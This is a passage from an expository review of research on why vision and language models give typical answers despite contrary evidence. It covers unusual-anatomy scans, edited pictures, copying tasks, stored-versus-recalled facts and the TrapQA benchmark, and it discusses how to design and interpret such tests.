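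This ratio should be compared with the one for humans. Typical answers also made up 69% of the students' errors. This may be partly because some questions have only two plausible answers, such as which side of the body the tip of the heart is on, so any error on an atypical image is automatically the typical answer. The main difference is that the students made far fewer errors than the models.

### Results on unusual anatomy

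The full test has 200 images, half of them typical, and 34 different questions. The images include X-rays, ultrasound, several kinds of scan and ordinary photographs. Across 25 models, mean accuracy was 71% on typical anatomy and 28% on atypical anatomy. GPT-5 scored highest on the atypical images, at 43.9%.

The three medical students were in their third, fourth and sixth years and had little experience of radiology. Even the lowest-scoring student got 81.0% of the atypical images right, so the evidence was visible in the images. The models answered "two kidneys" for nearly every fused kidney. They also gave the usual number of ureters (the tubes from the kidneys to the bladder) in 84% of cases where a patient had an extra one.

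An average over such a mixed set depends on which conditions it contains. On 16 of the 34 questions, GPT-5 got every atypical image wrong. Some questions have many more images than others, and when Mayer and colleagues weighted the questions equally, GPT-5's gap between typical and atypical anatomy grew from 36 points to 46. A single score for "unusual anatomy" is therefore a poor guide to any one condition, and a hospital worried about horseshoe kidneys would learn more from the results for that condition.

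### Why the typical half is needed

A model can also do well on the atypical half for a bad reason. For 70 of their images, Mayer and colleagues replaced the question about anatomy with a clinical decision. One question showed an ultrasound from a twin or triplet pregnancy, stated that one neonatal resuscitation team was on call for the delivery, and asked whether that was enough. GPT-5 scored 88.6% for atypical anatomy and 22.9% for typical anatomy. The three models tested tended to choose the more cautious option, which was right for the atypical patients and wrong for the typical ones, so GPT-5's high score did not mean it had become better at recognising unusual anatomy. A tester with only the atypical half would have concluded that GPT-5 handled it well. The experiment was small, and Mayer and colleagues warn that its results depend heavily on the wording of the questions.

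Yes-or-no questions cause similar trouble. Chen and colleagues asked whether a mouth has two rows of teeth and not three. The right answer is "yes" for the ordinary picture and "no" for the edited one. Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) scored 90.3% on the edited pictures, the best of eight models, and 87.7% on the ordinary ones, the worst. Chen and colleagues suspect that some cautious models lean towards "no", which would raise scores on edited pictures and lower them on ordinary ones. When Gemini chose among four answers, the usual gap returned, with 81.7% accuracy on edited pictures and 89.0% on ordinary ones. Alzahrani and colleagues left yes-or-no questions out of CounterCount because earlier research had found the opposite tendency, towards "yes". It is safer to ask for a number or to offer several options.

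The wording should also be neutral about whether anything is unusual. For one pair of pictures, Chen and colleagues asked "What is unusual about the hands in this image?" even when both hands had five fingers. Using the same question for both pictures keeps the comparison fair, but this question gives the model a hint on the edited picture and a false premise on the ordinary one.

Text-only tests often include unusual cases without matched typical ones. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026), for example, has 100 short questions in which the obvious answer is wrong. In one, a person has to return a rental car to an agency across the street and asks whether to walk or drive. Claude Opus 4.6 with thinking scored 80.3%, and GPT-5.4 without thinking scored 70.7%. Recent models therefore still get some of these questions wrong, but the scores don't measure how they would do if the obvious answer were right.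 In a matched question, the person could be collecting a receipt from the same agency, so walking would make sense. Without such questions, a model that looks for a catch every time would score high, but it might also advise people to drive across the street for a receipt. Tang also had no formal human baseline, so the claim that people find the questions easy is based on how the questions were designed.

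### Real cases and edited pictures

Matched images of real patients come from different people and often from different machines, so they differ in more than the anatomy being tested. Mayer and colleagues checked that image quality was similar in the two halves. They also reduced the resolution and contrast of all the images and added noise, and the gap between the halves remained. But unusual anatomy may still be somewhat harder to read. The students' accuracy was 8 points lower on the atypical images, so perhaps 8 of the 36 points that GPT-5 lost reflect harder images. This correction is rough, because the images that are hard for students may not be the ones that are hard for a model.

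Edited pictures avoid most of this problem. The two pictures in a CounterCount pair differ in only one count, and people did almost equally well on both. The pictures are also new, so no model can have been trained on them. Mayer and colleagues used public images, some of which may have been in the models' training data.

Questions about clearly edited pictures can still be hard, however. *Vision Language Models are Biased* tested five models from 2025 on altered pictures of animals, logos, flags, chess pieces and game boards, as well as optical illusions and patterned grids. The models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) answered every question about a small set of unaltered pictures correctly, but averaged 17% on the main test. They gave the expected wrong answer 76% of the time. People working under a time limit scored from about 45% to 96%, so some of the material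 was hard for them too. For example, a logo on a photographed car can be very small, and counting the rows of a game board takes care.

Alzahrani and colleagues kept most of their counts low for this reason. Even so, accuracy on their edited pictures was 69% when the right answer was two but 20% when it was seven or more. Accuracy on ordinary pictures did not decline in this way, presumably because a model can use a learned fact, such as the number of legs on a spider, instead of counting.

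The human baselines in these studies measure different things. Alzahrani and colleagues screened people with a short counting test, then had 25 of them answer each question and used the majority answer. A majority vote removes individual slips, so their 97.5% on edited pictures is probably higher than one person would get. The students' 83.0% on atypical anatomy is an average of individual scores. Individual scores are better for judging whether a model could replace one reader, while a majority vote is better for checking that a picture is clear.

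Edited pictures can also help show what triggers the typical answer, because the tester controls everything in them. *Vision Language Models are Biased* reports that removing the backgrounds from its pictures raised mean accuracy from 17% to 38% and lowered the bias rate from 76% to 35%. Alzahrani and colleagues blurred everything except the parts to be counted, which raised accuracy by 4.3 points. They also replaced names such as "parrot" in the question with "animal", which made almost no difference. In their pictures, seeing a familiar animal seems to be enough to trigger the usual count.

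It also matters whether an edit removes parts or adds them. In CounterCount, models gave the usual count for 64% to 67% of pictures with missing parts, but for only 22% to 36% of those with extra parts. The animals in *Vision Language Models are Biased* all had an extra leg, so that part of the test could not show this difference. A good test includes both kinds of edit, as well as changes to things other than counts. Chen and colleagues also used odd relations, such as mice hunting a cat, and odd properties, such as a blue banana. When choosing among four answers, GPT-5.4 (2026) got 48% of their unusual counts right, 58% of the properties and 71% of the relations, compared with 90% to 97% on the ordinary versions.

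Edited pictures have two weaknesses. The first is that image generators also learn what is usual. *Vision Language Models are Biased* reports that a generator asked for an Audi logo with five rings often drew the normal four. People therefore have to check every picture, as Alzahrani and colleagues did for their own set. They criticise Chen and colleagues for including ambiguous images. The second weakness is that edited pictures can show things that don't occur, such as a giraffe with five heads, so a tester can't use them to work out how many real cases a model would get wrong. A tester can do this for horseshoe kidneys, because their frequency in patients is known. Real cases are therefore better for estimating harm, though edited pictures are better for finding out why a model errs.

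Of these tests, CounterCount includes the most recent models. Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, had the highest score of the 16 models on ordinary pictures (96.9%) but scored only 47.5% on edited ones. Two open models, Gemma-4-31B (64.6%) and Qwen3.8-27B (62.1%), did better on the edited pictures. Someone choosing a model by its score on ordinary pictures would have picked the wrong one for unusual cases. These scores are for models with thinking turned off. None of the tests in this section includes a model released after September 2026.

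### Copying as a simpler test

Before these image tests, researchers used copying tasks to study the same conflict in text. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes several. It reports on a contest that offered prizes for tasks on which larger models do worse. In "Resisting Correction", the model has to repeat a sentence exactly, including an error such as "prios" for "priors". In "Memo Trap", it has to follow an instruction to end "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy" instead of "fonder", the ending of the well-known saying.

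These tasks require neither eyesight nor stored facts, because the prompt contains the answer. In a sample of items from each task, people agreed with the intended answer every time. Language models of the time often favored the familiar wording, and in most model families this tendency grew with size. On Memo Trap, GPT-4 (2023) scored below chance and below every GPT-3 model. On Resisting Correction, the trend with size was stronger in some post-trained models.

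Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested Google's PaLM models with up to 540 billion parameters. On six of the contest's eleven tasks, including these two, accuracy first fell with model size and then partly recovered. On Resisting Correction, the largest PaLM was still not clearly better than the smallest. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) found that every model it tested did better on Resisting Correction when given more room to think.

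Copying tests are easy to run and still useful as a quick check, but they can't replace matched pairs. Each item offers only two options, the familiar wording and the right one, so every error is a typical answer and the bias rate gives no information beyond accuracy. Past results on these tests are also a reason not to assume that a trend with model size will continue.

### Larger models, warnings and thinking

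Image tests give conflicting results on the effect of model size. Mayer and colleagues compared five Qwen3-VL models with 2 billion to 235 billion parameters. From the smallest to the largest, accuracy rose from 71.0% to 78.0% on typical anatomy but only from 25.0% to 25.9% on atypical anatomy. Chen and colleagues tested the same family on edited pictures and found that accuracy rose from 36% to 51% between the 2-billion and 32-billion versions. In CounterCount, larger models also did better in every open model family except Gemma 3. The results may differ because larger models get better at seeing everyday objects but have learned little more about medical scans, though nobody has tested this explanation. The anatomy result is more relevant for medical use.

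Warning the model about unusual cases helps somewhat. When Mayer and colleagues told eight models that an image "might contain rare cases or non-standard anatomy", accuracy on atypical images rose by 4 to 14 points for seven of them and fell by 6 points for GLM-4.5V. The researchers also tried nine other prompts on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, including instructions to describe the image first, to reconsider the answer, or to reason in German, which they hoped would avoid habits learned from English text. Neither these prompts nor two solved examples closed the gap. In CounterCount, a warning that some pictures had been altered raised the models' mean accuracy on edited pictures by 4.3 points. People's scores hardly changed, since they were already counting what they saw.

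Asking a model whether anything looks unusual cannot replace asking it a specific question. When Mayer and colleagues asked whether an image showed anything atypical, most models said yes for most images, in both the typical and atypical halves of the test. Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right condition in only 34% of the atypical images that it flagged.

More thinking had little effect on accuracy for images of unusual anatomy. Switching GPT-5 from low to high thinking raised its accuracy on typical images from 78.9% to 84.9%, but its accuracy on atypical images stayed at 43%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, accuracy on atypical images changed by no more than 4 percentage points.

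The results on edited pictures are more favourable to thinking but harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues found that the thinking version of Qwen3-VL beat the ordinary version at every size tested, by 17 points for the smallest model and 8 for the largest. The two versions were also trained differently, so thinking may not explain the whole gap. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, accuracy rose to about 40% as the thinking got longer, then fell. This was a correlation across questions, and models may think longer about the questions they find hardest.

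Mayer and colleagues also let the models answer "Unsure". On average, the models did so for 2.5% of atypical images and 3.1% of typical ones, so these answers did not help identify the atypical cases. These results don't settle whether better abstention rules could identify them, or whether training can make models rely on the image.

### What a blanket correction costs

The largest change in the anatomy test came from a prompt that reversed the prior. Mayer and colleagues told three models that the image was likely to show atypical anatomy, named an atypical answer, and told them to answer differently only if they saw direct evidence in the image. The named answer was correct for atypical images. For typical images, it was the correct answer for another patient with unusual anatomy, so it was wrong.

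| | Atypical, normal prompt | Atypical, reversed prompt | Typical, normal prompt | Typical, reversed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 44% | 95% | 80% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40% | 82% | 81% | 43% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 41% | 50% | 67% | 57% |

The prompt contained the answer, so GPT-5's 95% doesn't show that it had learned to see unusual anatomy. A hospital couldn't use this prompt, because it would have to know the answer in advance. GPT-5's 38-point drop in accuracy on the typical images is more revealing. Those images showed ordinary anatomy, and the prompt included an instruction to follow direct evidence, but a false hint overrode the image, just as the model's own prior does in the usual kind of error.

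The test has equal numbers of typical and atypical images, but a clinic does not see equal numbers of such patients. If *p* is the share of patients who are atypical, then

overall accuracy = (1 − *p*) × accuracy on typical cases + *p* × accuracy on atypical cases

Suppose that one patient in 1,000 is atypical. For GPT-5 this gives

normal prompt: 0.999 × 79.9% + 0.001 × 43.9% = 79.9%

reversed prompt: 0.999 × 42% + 0.001 × 95% = 42.1%

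In the first result, GPT-5 with the normal prompt gets more than half of the atypical patients wrong, but its overall accuracy is the same as its accuracy on typical patients to one decimal place. Overall accuracy would be 79.8% if it got every atypical patient wrong and 79.9% if it got every one right, so no one could detect the problem, or a fix, from that figure.

The second result shows how many new errors come from correcting every case in the same way. Among 100,000 patients, 100 are atypical, and the reversed prompt gives the right answer for about 51 more of them. It also gives the wrong answer for about 37,900 more of the typical patients, or roughly 740 new errors for each one it removes. Using it could be worthwhile only if a wrong answer about an atypical patient did more than about 740 times as much harm as one about a typical patient. The calculation also overstates the reversed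 prompt's accuracy, because in real use the prompt could not name the right unusual condition each time.

A tester who averaged accuracy across the two halves of the benchmark would reach the opposite conclusion. With equal numbers of typical and atypical images, GPT-5 scores 61.9% with the normal prompt and 68.5% with the reversed one, so the harmful prompt looks like an improvement. It is better only where more than about 43% of patients are atypical. A report should therefore give the accuracies for typical and atypical images separately and combine them only with a realistic value of *p*.

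The same arithmetic applies to milder corrections, such as a warning in the prompt. If one patient in 1,000 is atypical, the warning's best gain, 14 points, means 14 more right answers per 100,000 patients. Just 14 new errors among the 99,900 typical patients would cancel that gain. A test with 100 typical images is far too small to detect this, because even if it showed no new errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 3% (by a standard statistical rule, three divided by the number of cases). Ruling out 14 errors in 100,000 would take about 21,000 typical images without a single new error. If missing an unusual patient is ten times as harmful as an error on an ordinary one, about 2,100 would be enough. Ordinary scans are easy to find, so a test can include many more typical images than atypical ones.

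## Telling a missing fact from one the model cannot reach or ignores

When the evidence is in an image or a prompt, a wrong typical answer is clearly overwriting. A fact that has to come from the model's parameters is harder to judge, since the model may never have stored it. Consider Daniel Ceccaldi, the French-speaking actor with an Italian-sounding surname. If a model treats him as a native speaker of Italian, there are three possible explanations:

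- The model never stored the fact and guessed from the name.
- The model stored the fact, but a short question about Ceccaldi doesn't bring it out.
- The model answers "French" to a question about Ceccaldi alone, but a stronger association wins when it has to use the fact, for instance to decide which of two actors a description fits.

An accuracy score can't tell these errors apart, but they need different repairs.

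### The checks and the repairs

Start with a task that the model got wrong, and identify the fact that decides it. Then run these checks with web search and other tools turned off:

1. Ask for the fact alone, in a new conversation, several times. If the model is usually right, it can recall the fact but didn't use it in the task.
2. If it is usually wrong, find a text that states the fact and that the model probably trained on, such as a Wikipedia article. Give the model this text up to the point just before the fact, with thinking turned off, and let it complete the sentence. A correct completion suggests that the model stored the fact but can't recall it from a short question.
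3. If the completion is wrong, give the same text again and follow it with a direct question. Chat models sometimes continue a sentence in a sensible way that doesn't mention the fact. If this fails too, the model probably never stored it.

| What the model can do | Diagnosis | Repair to try first |
|---|---|---|
| It can't produce the fact even after the original text | Never stored | Supply a document, or train on more text that states the fact |
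| It produces the fact after the original text but not in answer to a short question | Stored but not recalled | Turn thinking on, or train the model to recall better |
| It answers the short question but fails the task | Recalled but not used | Put the fact in the prompt, or have the model state it before answering |

A model can pass the completion check by using clues in the text. If the passage about Ceccaldi describes a career in French cinema, a model could complete it with "French" without having stored anything about him. A tester can replace his name with an invented one and run the check again. If the model still writes "French", the clues were enough to produce the answer. Without such clues, a correct completion is stronger evidence that the model has stored the fact when the fact is atypical than when it is typical, because a guess from the name would have been wrong.

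### The older view that rare facts are missing

Early research on rare facts largely assumed the first explanation. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured how a model's accuracy on a question depends on the number of relevant training documents. For the question of where Dante was born, a document counted as relevant if it mentioned both Dante and Florence. To find these documents, they used software to identify the people, places and things named in 2.1 terabytes of training text.

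BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when there were around 10 relevant documents, and over 55% when there were around 10,000. The counts were rough. In a check of 300 questions with one relevant document each, only 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, so a count of 10 may mean that only about three documents stated the fact.

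Two results suggest that rare questions are not inherently harder. People who had the necessary text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, and so did models when they received the right paragraph. To test whether the number of relevant documents affects accuracy, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters, then deleted every document relevant to a sample of questions, which removed about 30% of the training text, and trained it again. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents but changed little on those that had few, because the first model had also done badly on them.

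Larger models did better, but accuracy rose slowly with size. Kandpal and colleagues fitted a line to BLOOM's accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. By extending the line, they estimated that a model would need more than 10^18 parameters to match people or a strong specialised system, which is millions of times the size of any model they tested. Their introduction gives a lower figure of 10^15. Adding more text of the same kind also seemed unlikely to help much, because facts that were rare in one of the five text collections they examined tended to be rare in the others.

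Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion without access to training data. They built PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions covering 16 kinds of fact, such as a film's director or a person's occupation. They took the facts from Wikidata, a public database, and measured popularity by monthly Wikipedia page views. They tested ten models, including GPT-3, which got 35% of the questions right.

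On the 4,000 least popular questions, a GPT-Neo model with 6 billion parameters got 15% right, one with 20 billion got 16%, and the strongest GPT-3 model got 19%. Some of these right answers were probably guesses, so accuracy on rare facts can overstate what a model has stored. Mallen and colleagues found that models often gave the most common answer for a kind of fact, such as "red" for a colour, and that popularity affected accuracy least for facts that were easy to guess, such as a person's country.

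Counting right answers can also understate what a model has stored, and this turned out to matter more. Both studies asked short questions and counted the right answers, so a fact that a model had stored but couldn't recall looked the same as a missing one. The retraining experiment shows that a model needs documents about a fact to answer questions about it, but not that a model with only a few such documents stores nothing. *Head-to-Tail* (2023) likewise found that GPT-4's accuracy fell from popular subjects to obscure ones, and attributed this to a lack of training data.

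There were good reasons to expect rare facts to be missing from a model. The survey by Badhe and colleagues explains that a fact's expected influence on a model's parameters during training is proportional to how often it appears, so later training on common material can erase what a rare fact contributed. But the survey also describes how a model can fail to output a fact it has stored. Many systems choose each next word only from the most probable candidates, and the right word for a rare fact may fall just outside that group.

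### Stored facts that a short question doesn't bring out

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested storage and recall separately. Their benchmark, WikiProfile, has 2,150 facts from Wikipedia with ten questions about each. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another band, Friends Again. The questions about it are of three kinds:

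- Two test encoding. One gives the opening of the Wikipedia article, up to the words "along with bassist", for the model to complete. The other gives much the same text followed by a question about the bassist's name.
- Four test recall without the article. Two ask for the bassist who formed the band, once in the article's wording and once in everyday language. The other two run in reverse, giving Paterson's name and asking for the band.
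- Four repeat the recall questions with a choice of four answers.

A model answers each question eight times, and another model grades the answers. The grade of a question *q* is

*g*(*q*) = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers)

The model *encodes* a fact if the grade is above 0.5 on at least one of the two encoding questions, with thinking turned off. It *knows* the fact if the grade is above 0.5 on all four recall questions. Calderon and colleagues measure knowledge with and without thinking, which sorts facts into five profiles:

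- *Encoding failure*: the model neither encodes nor knows the fact.
- *Recall failure*: it encodes the fact but doesn't know it, even with thinking.
- *Recall with thinking*: it encodes the fact but knows it only with thinking.
- *Direct recall*: it encodes the fact and knows it without thinking.
- *Inference without encoding*: it fails the encoding questions but knows the fact with thinking, perhaps by working it out from other facts.

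They tested 13 models. The table covers eight and leaves out inference without encoding, which was about 1% or less for each of the eight. The last column is calculated from their figures.

| | Encoding failure | Recall failure | Recall with thinking | Direct recall | Direct recall as a share of encoded facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6% | 10.9% | 14.9% | 72.2% | 74% |
| GPT-5 | 4.0% | 12.2% | 21.5% | 61.6% | 65% |
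| GPT-5.2 | 6.8% | 17.6% | 17.9% | 56.6% | 61% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.1% | 19.6% | 10.3% | 65.7% | 69% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 14.9% | 28.1% | 14.6% | 41.1% | 49% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1% | 31.6% | 8.6% | 36.2% | 47% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.7% | 28.9% | 3.6% | 10.4% | 24% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2% | 13.0% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 6% |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but without thinking they failed to recall a quarter to a third of all the facts despite having encoded them. Even with thinking, recall failures made up about three quarters of the facts that GPT-5 couldn't produce, and a larger share for Gemini 3 Pro. The smallest Gemma model had not encoded most of the facts.

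The results for rare facts contradict the older view most directly. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones.

Multiplying these rates gives the result of an ordinary test, which would have found that Gemini 3 Pro directly recalled about 60% of all rare facts (0.945 × 0.633) and 84% of popular ones. If the model had stored rare facts as often as popular ones but recalled them no better, the 60% would have risen to 63%. If it had recalled stored rare facts as well as stored popular ones, the 60% would have risen to 80%. Most of the gap therefore comes from recall, but a test like PopQA would have counted all of it as missing knowledge.

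Reverse questions were harder too. GPT-5 answered the direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded and the reverse questions for 74%. With four answers to choose from, reverse questions were no harder, and nine models did better on them. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models store the connection in both directions but can't recall it in reverse. A simpler explanation is that models can work backward from the options. When "Love and Money" is one of them, a model can start from the band and check whether its bassist was Paterson, which needs only the direct connection. Multiple-choice questions are therefore a poor test of whether a model could produce the answer unaided.

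Rewording a question made no significant difference in any of 104 comparisons, so for facts like these, trying a third or fourth wording of a short question is unlikely to help much. Supplying the original context or turning on thinking is more likely to help.

### How thinking brings a stored fact back

In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that the models had encoded but didn't directly recall, and less than 20% of the facts they had not encoded. This difference is larger than one would expect if thinking mainly helped models make better guesses.

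Thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest, raising Gemini 3 Pro's recall of encoded facts by 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 points for popular ones. It also made these models more consistent across repeated attempts, so they were not just producing a wider range of guesses. The Gemma models have no special training for thinking. Instructing them to reason step by step made them more likely to give at least one right answer in eight attempts, but also less consistent. How well thinking improves recall may therefore depend on how developers trained the model.

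It is odd that thinking helps with a question about a band's bassist, since there is nothing to work out. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found two reasons in experiments with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first is that a model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so a longer text gives it more computation before it has to answer. They replaced the model's thinking with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. This filler raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of factual questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. On the first set, the benefit shrank once the filler grew beyond about 2,000 tokens.

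Second, the content of the thinking helps. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the related facts that the model mentioned while thinking, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and gave the model the rest with thinking turned off. This short list recovered most of the benefit of thinking, measured by how often at least one of many attempts was right. Thinking about a band's home town and other members, for example, could recreate part of the context in which the model learned who the bassist was.

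This also creates a risk, because the model may invent the related facts. Gekhman and colleagues checked the facts in the model's thinking against web searches and found that false ones made a wrong final answer substantially more likely. In a simulation, accuracy improved when they favoured attempts whose intermediate facts were all true. This could be a practical safeguard, but it requires a way to check those facts.

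Training can improve recall directly. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, to answer trivia questions without documents. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and training makes the rewarded ones, here the correct ones, more likely. Its accuracy rose from 60.1% to 70.0% on new trivia questions and from 30.7% to 34.9% on questions taken from Google searches. On SimpleQA, a set of much harder factual questions, it rose only from 3.5% to 4.1%, which was not statistically significant.

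The SimpleQA result could mean that this training doesn't help with obscure facts, or that a model of this size never stored them. The completion check could show which, by testing whether the model can complete the SimpleQA facts in their original context. If it can complete most of them, better recall training would be worth pursuing. If it can't, such training wouldn't help.

### How far the WikiProfile results go

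The 95% to 98% figure is for facts from Wikipedia, which developers probably prioritize in training. Even its least-viewed pages cover subjects that someone considered worth an article. A fact that appears only in a local newspaper or an old parish register may well be missing from every model. The benchmark also compares popular pages with unpopular ones, not typical facts with atypical ones. It was meant to exclude facts that a model could guess, so it is a fair test of whether models store facts, but it doesn't show how often a typical answer replaced the true one.

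Calderon and colleagues also infer from a model's behaviour whether it has encoded a fact. The opening text averages 116 words and may sometimes let a model deduce the answer, even with thinking off. Conversely, a model may have learned the fact from a different source and fail to complete Wikipedia's version. The researchers can't look inside GPT-5 or Gemini to settle such cases.

A more serious problem is that the two definitions are not equally strict. A model counts as encoding a fact if it passes just one of two questions, but as knowing it only if it passes all four. Suppose a model had a 90% chance of passing each question, independently of the others. It would encode 99% of facts (1 − 0.1²) but know only 66% (0.9⁴), even though both kinds of question were equally easy for it. These figures are close to the results for GPT-5.

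The real questions about a fact are not independent, so this overstates the problem, and the figures for direct questions alone give a better idea of its size. By the full definition, which also requires correct answers to reverse questions, GPT-5 failed to recall 35% of the facts it had encoded. It failed on the direct questions for 17%, so about half of the failures come from adding the reverse questions. A 17% failure rate is still substantial, and it is closer to what someone who asks only direct questions should expect.

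Profiling a leading model on the whole benchmark costs about $500. Most of that pays for repetition, so a team that wants to diagnose a few dozen errors can run the same checks for very little money.

### Facts that the model recalls but doesn't use

The third explanation needs a different test, in which the model has to apply a fact while something else points to the wrong answer. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) introduces such a test, called TrapQA. Its first part has 2,925 questions about pairs of scientists with very similar careers. Each question describes a scientist in terms that fit both, then adds a fact that rules one out.

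In one question, the model must choose whether Albert Einstein or Edward Witten is the theoretical physicist and mathematician who gave a prestigious lecture, belonged to the Royal Society and never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. Einstein won the prize, so the answer is Witten. In separate conversations, the model also answers two yes-or-no questions, called *probes*, about whether each man received the prize. If it gets both probes right but chooses Einstein in the original question, it appears to have had the facts it needed and not used them.

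| | Errors with names only | Both probes right | Errors when both probes were right | Errors with full profiles in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low thinking | 23.9% | 76.3% | 19.0% | 0.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high thinking | 6.2% | 86.3% | 2.6% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no thinking | 37.2% | 59.5% | 34.5% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, thinking | 10.6% | 79.3% | 6.0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2, low thinking | 11.8% | 85.5% | 7.9% | 0% |
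| GPT-5.2, high thinking | 10.3% | 87.0% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low thinking | 2.5% | 97.1% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high thinking | 3.2% | 97.7% | 2.6% | 0% |

Every model got some questions wrong despite answering both probes for them correctly. This was true of 198 of the 344 errors made by GPT-5.2 with low thinking. Gemini helped write the questions, so its lead over the other models may be unfair. The effect also extends beyond scientists, as GPT-5.2 got 11.4% wrong on a further 1,500 questions about athletes, musicians and buildings.

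However, a model may answer a yes-or-no probe correctly by luck, and the models answered each probe only once. GPT-5.2 with low thinking got exactly one probe right on 394 questions, and chose the wrong scientist on 34% of them. If, in the worst case, all of these wrong probe answers were 50-50 guesses, the model would have guessed right on about 394 other questions. At the same error rate, those questions would account for about 134 of the 198 errors. For Gemini 3.1 Pro with low thinking, lucky guesses would account for only 16 of 57 errors by the same calculation. The models therefore probably do fail to use facts they know, but less often than the raw figures suggest. Repeating each probe several times, or asking which prizes a person won, would give a firmer answer.

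The errors nearly disappeared when the prompt contained both scientists' profiles, so the models could evidently compare two people and apply the deciding fact when it was supplied. This suggests that in many cases the model never recalled the fact while choosing between the names, rather than recalling it but favoring a stronger association. These errors would then be another kind of recall failure, which would explain why more thinking cut Claude's errors by three quarters.

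The models also didn't make more errors when the wrong option was more famous. Hu and colleagues scored each scientist's fame from Wikipedia page views, page length and links. The wrong option was the more famous one in 61% of questions, and GPT-5.2 with high thinking made errors on 8.2% of these, compared with 13.5% of the rest. The other models showed the same pattern. Hu and colleagues suggest that links between a person and a particular university, award or job mislead the models. That is plausible, but they had no access to the training data and couldn't check which links were common in it.

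The prompts in the second part of TrapQA contain the deciding information, so recall can't be the main problem. The idea comes from asking whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, which many models get wrong. The short distance suggests walking, but the car has to be there. Hu and colleagues used a database of common word associations to build 500 everyday choices of this kind. In one, an inspector is waiting to test a trailer's brakes, and the model must choose between towing the trailer there and walking over without it.

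DeepSeek V3.2 without thinking chose wrongly in 36.4% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 16.2%, GPT-5.2 in 8.8% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 3.6%. These figures need some caution because GPT wrote the questions and Claude checked them, so two of the four model families helped make the test. The test also has no human scores to show how many questions are unclear. Like BrainBench, it has no matched cases in which the obvious choice is right.

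Hu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, three fixes: having the model identify the deciding condition before it answers, comparing its answer with facts it gives separately, and abstaining when the two conflict. The control with full profiles, however, supports putting the relevant facts in the prompt.

### What the TrapQA theorem assumes

Hu and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain such errors. In their model, a prompt contains cues, and each cue leads to an association learned in pretraining. At the car wash, the cue "50 metres" leads to the association that people walk short distances, while the cue "car wash" leads to the association that the car must be there. They call a cue and its association a path. The *shortcut path* is the one that leads to the wrong answer and was more frequent in pretraining. The theorem states that, approximately,

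P(wrong answer) / P(right answer) ≥ (*f*s / *f*r) × (*c*s / *c*r) ≥ 1

Here *f*s and *f*r are the frequencies of the shortcut path and the right path in pretraining, and *c*s and *c*r are the probabilities that each path, once the model follows it, produces its own answer. If the shortcut path was 20 times as frequent and both paths were equally likely to produce their own answers, the wrong answer would be at least 20 times as probable as the right one.

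The proof rests on three assumptions:

1. Only the two competing cues and their associations matter.
2. Once the choice has narrowed to these, nothing else in the prompt changes how probable they are relative to each other.
3. Each path leads almost only to its own answer, and the shortcut path is at least as sure of its answer as the right path is.

The theorem's conclusion depends almost entirely on the second assumption. In terms of Bayes' rule, that assumption sets the likelihood ratio to 1, so the posterior odds equal the prior odds. The shortcut path has the higher prior by definition, so it must also have the higher posterior. The theorem therefore describes what happens if a model relies only on its prior, but does not explain why a model would do so. Taken literally, it also implies that a model always prefers the wrong answer in such cases, but Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the right everyday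 action 96% of the time.

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption is a special case. They expect it to hold when two cues rarely appeared together in pretraining, so that the model never learned which matters more. In their more general version, the prompt can raise or lower the weight of each path by a factor of up to *B*, and the shortcut is sure to dominate only if it is more than *B*² times as frequent as the right path. With *B* = 10, the prompt could multiply the right path's weight by ten and divide the shortcut's by ten, so the shortcut would need to be more than 100 times as frequent.

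That version predicts that errors will appear once the imbalance in pretraining outweighs what the prompt can contribute. To test this, researchers would need a model with public training data, so that they could count both paths in the data and measure how strongly the prompt shifts the model's answers. TrapQA used commercial models and DeepSeek, so its error rates are compatible with the theorem but don't confirm it.

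### What larger models fix

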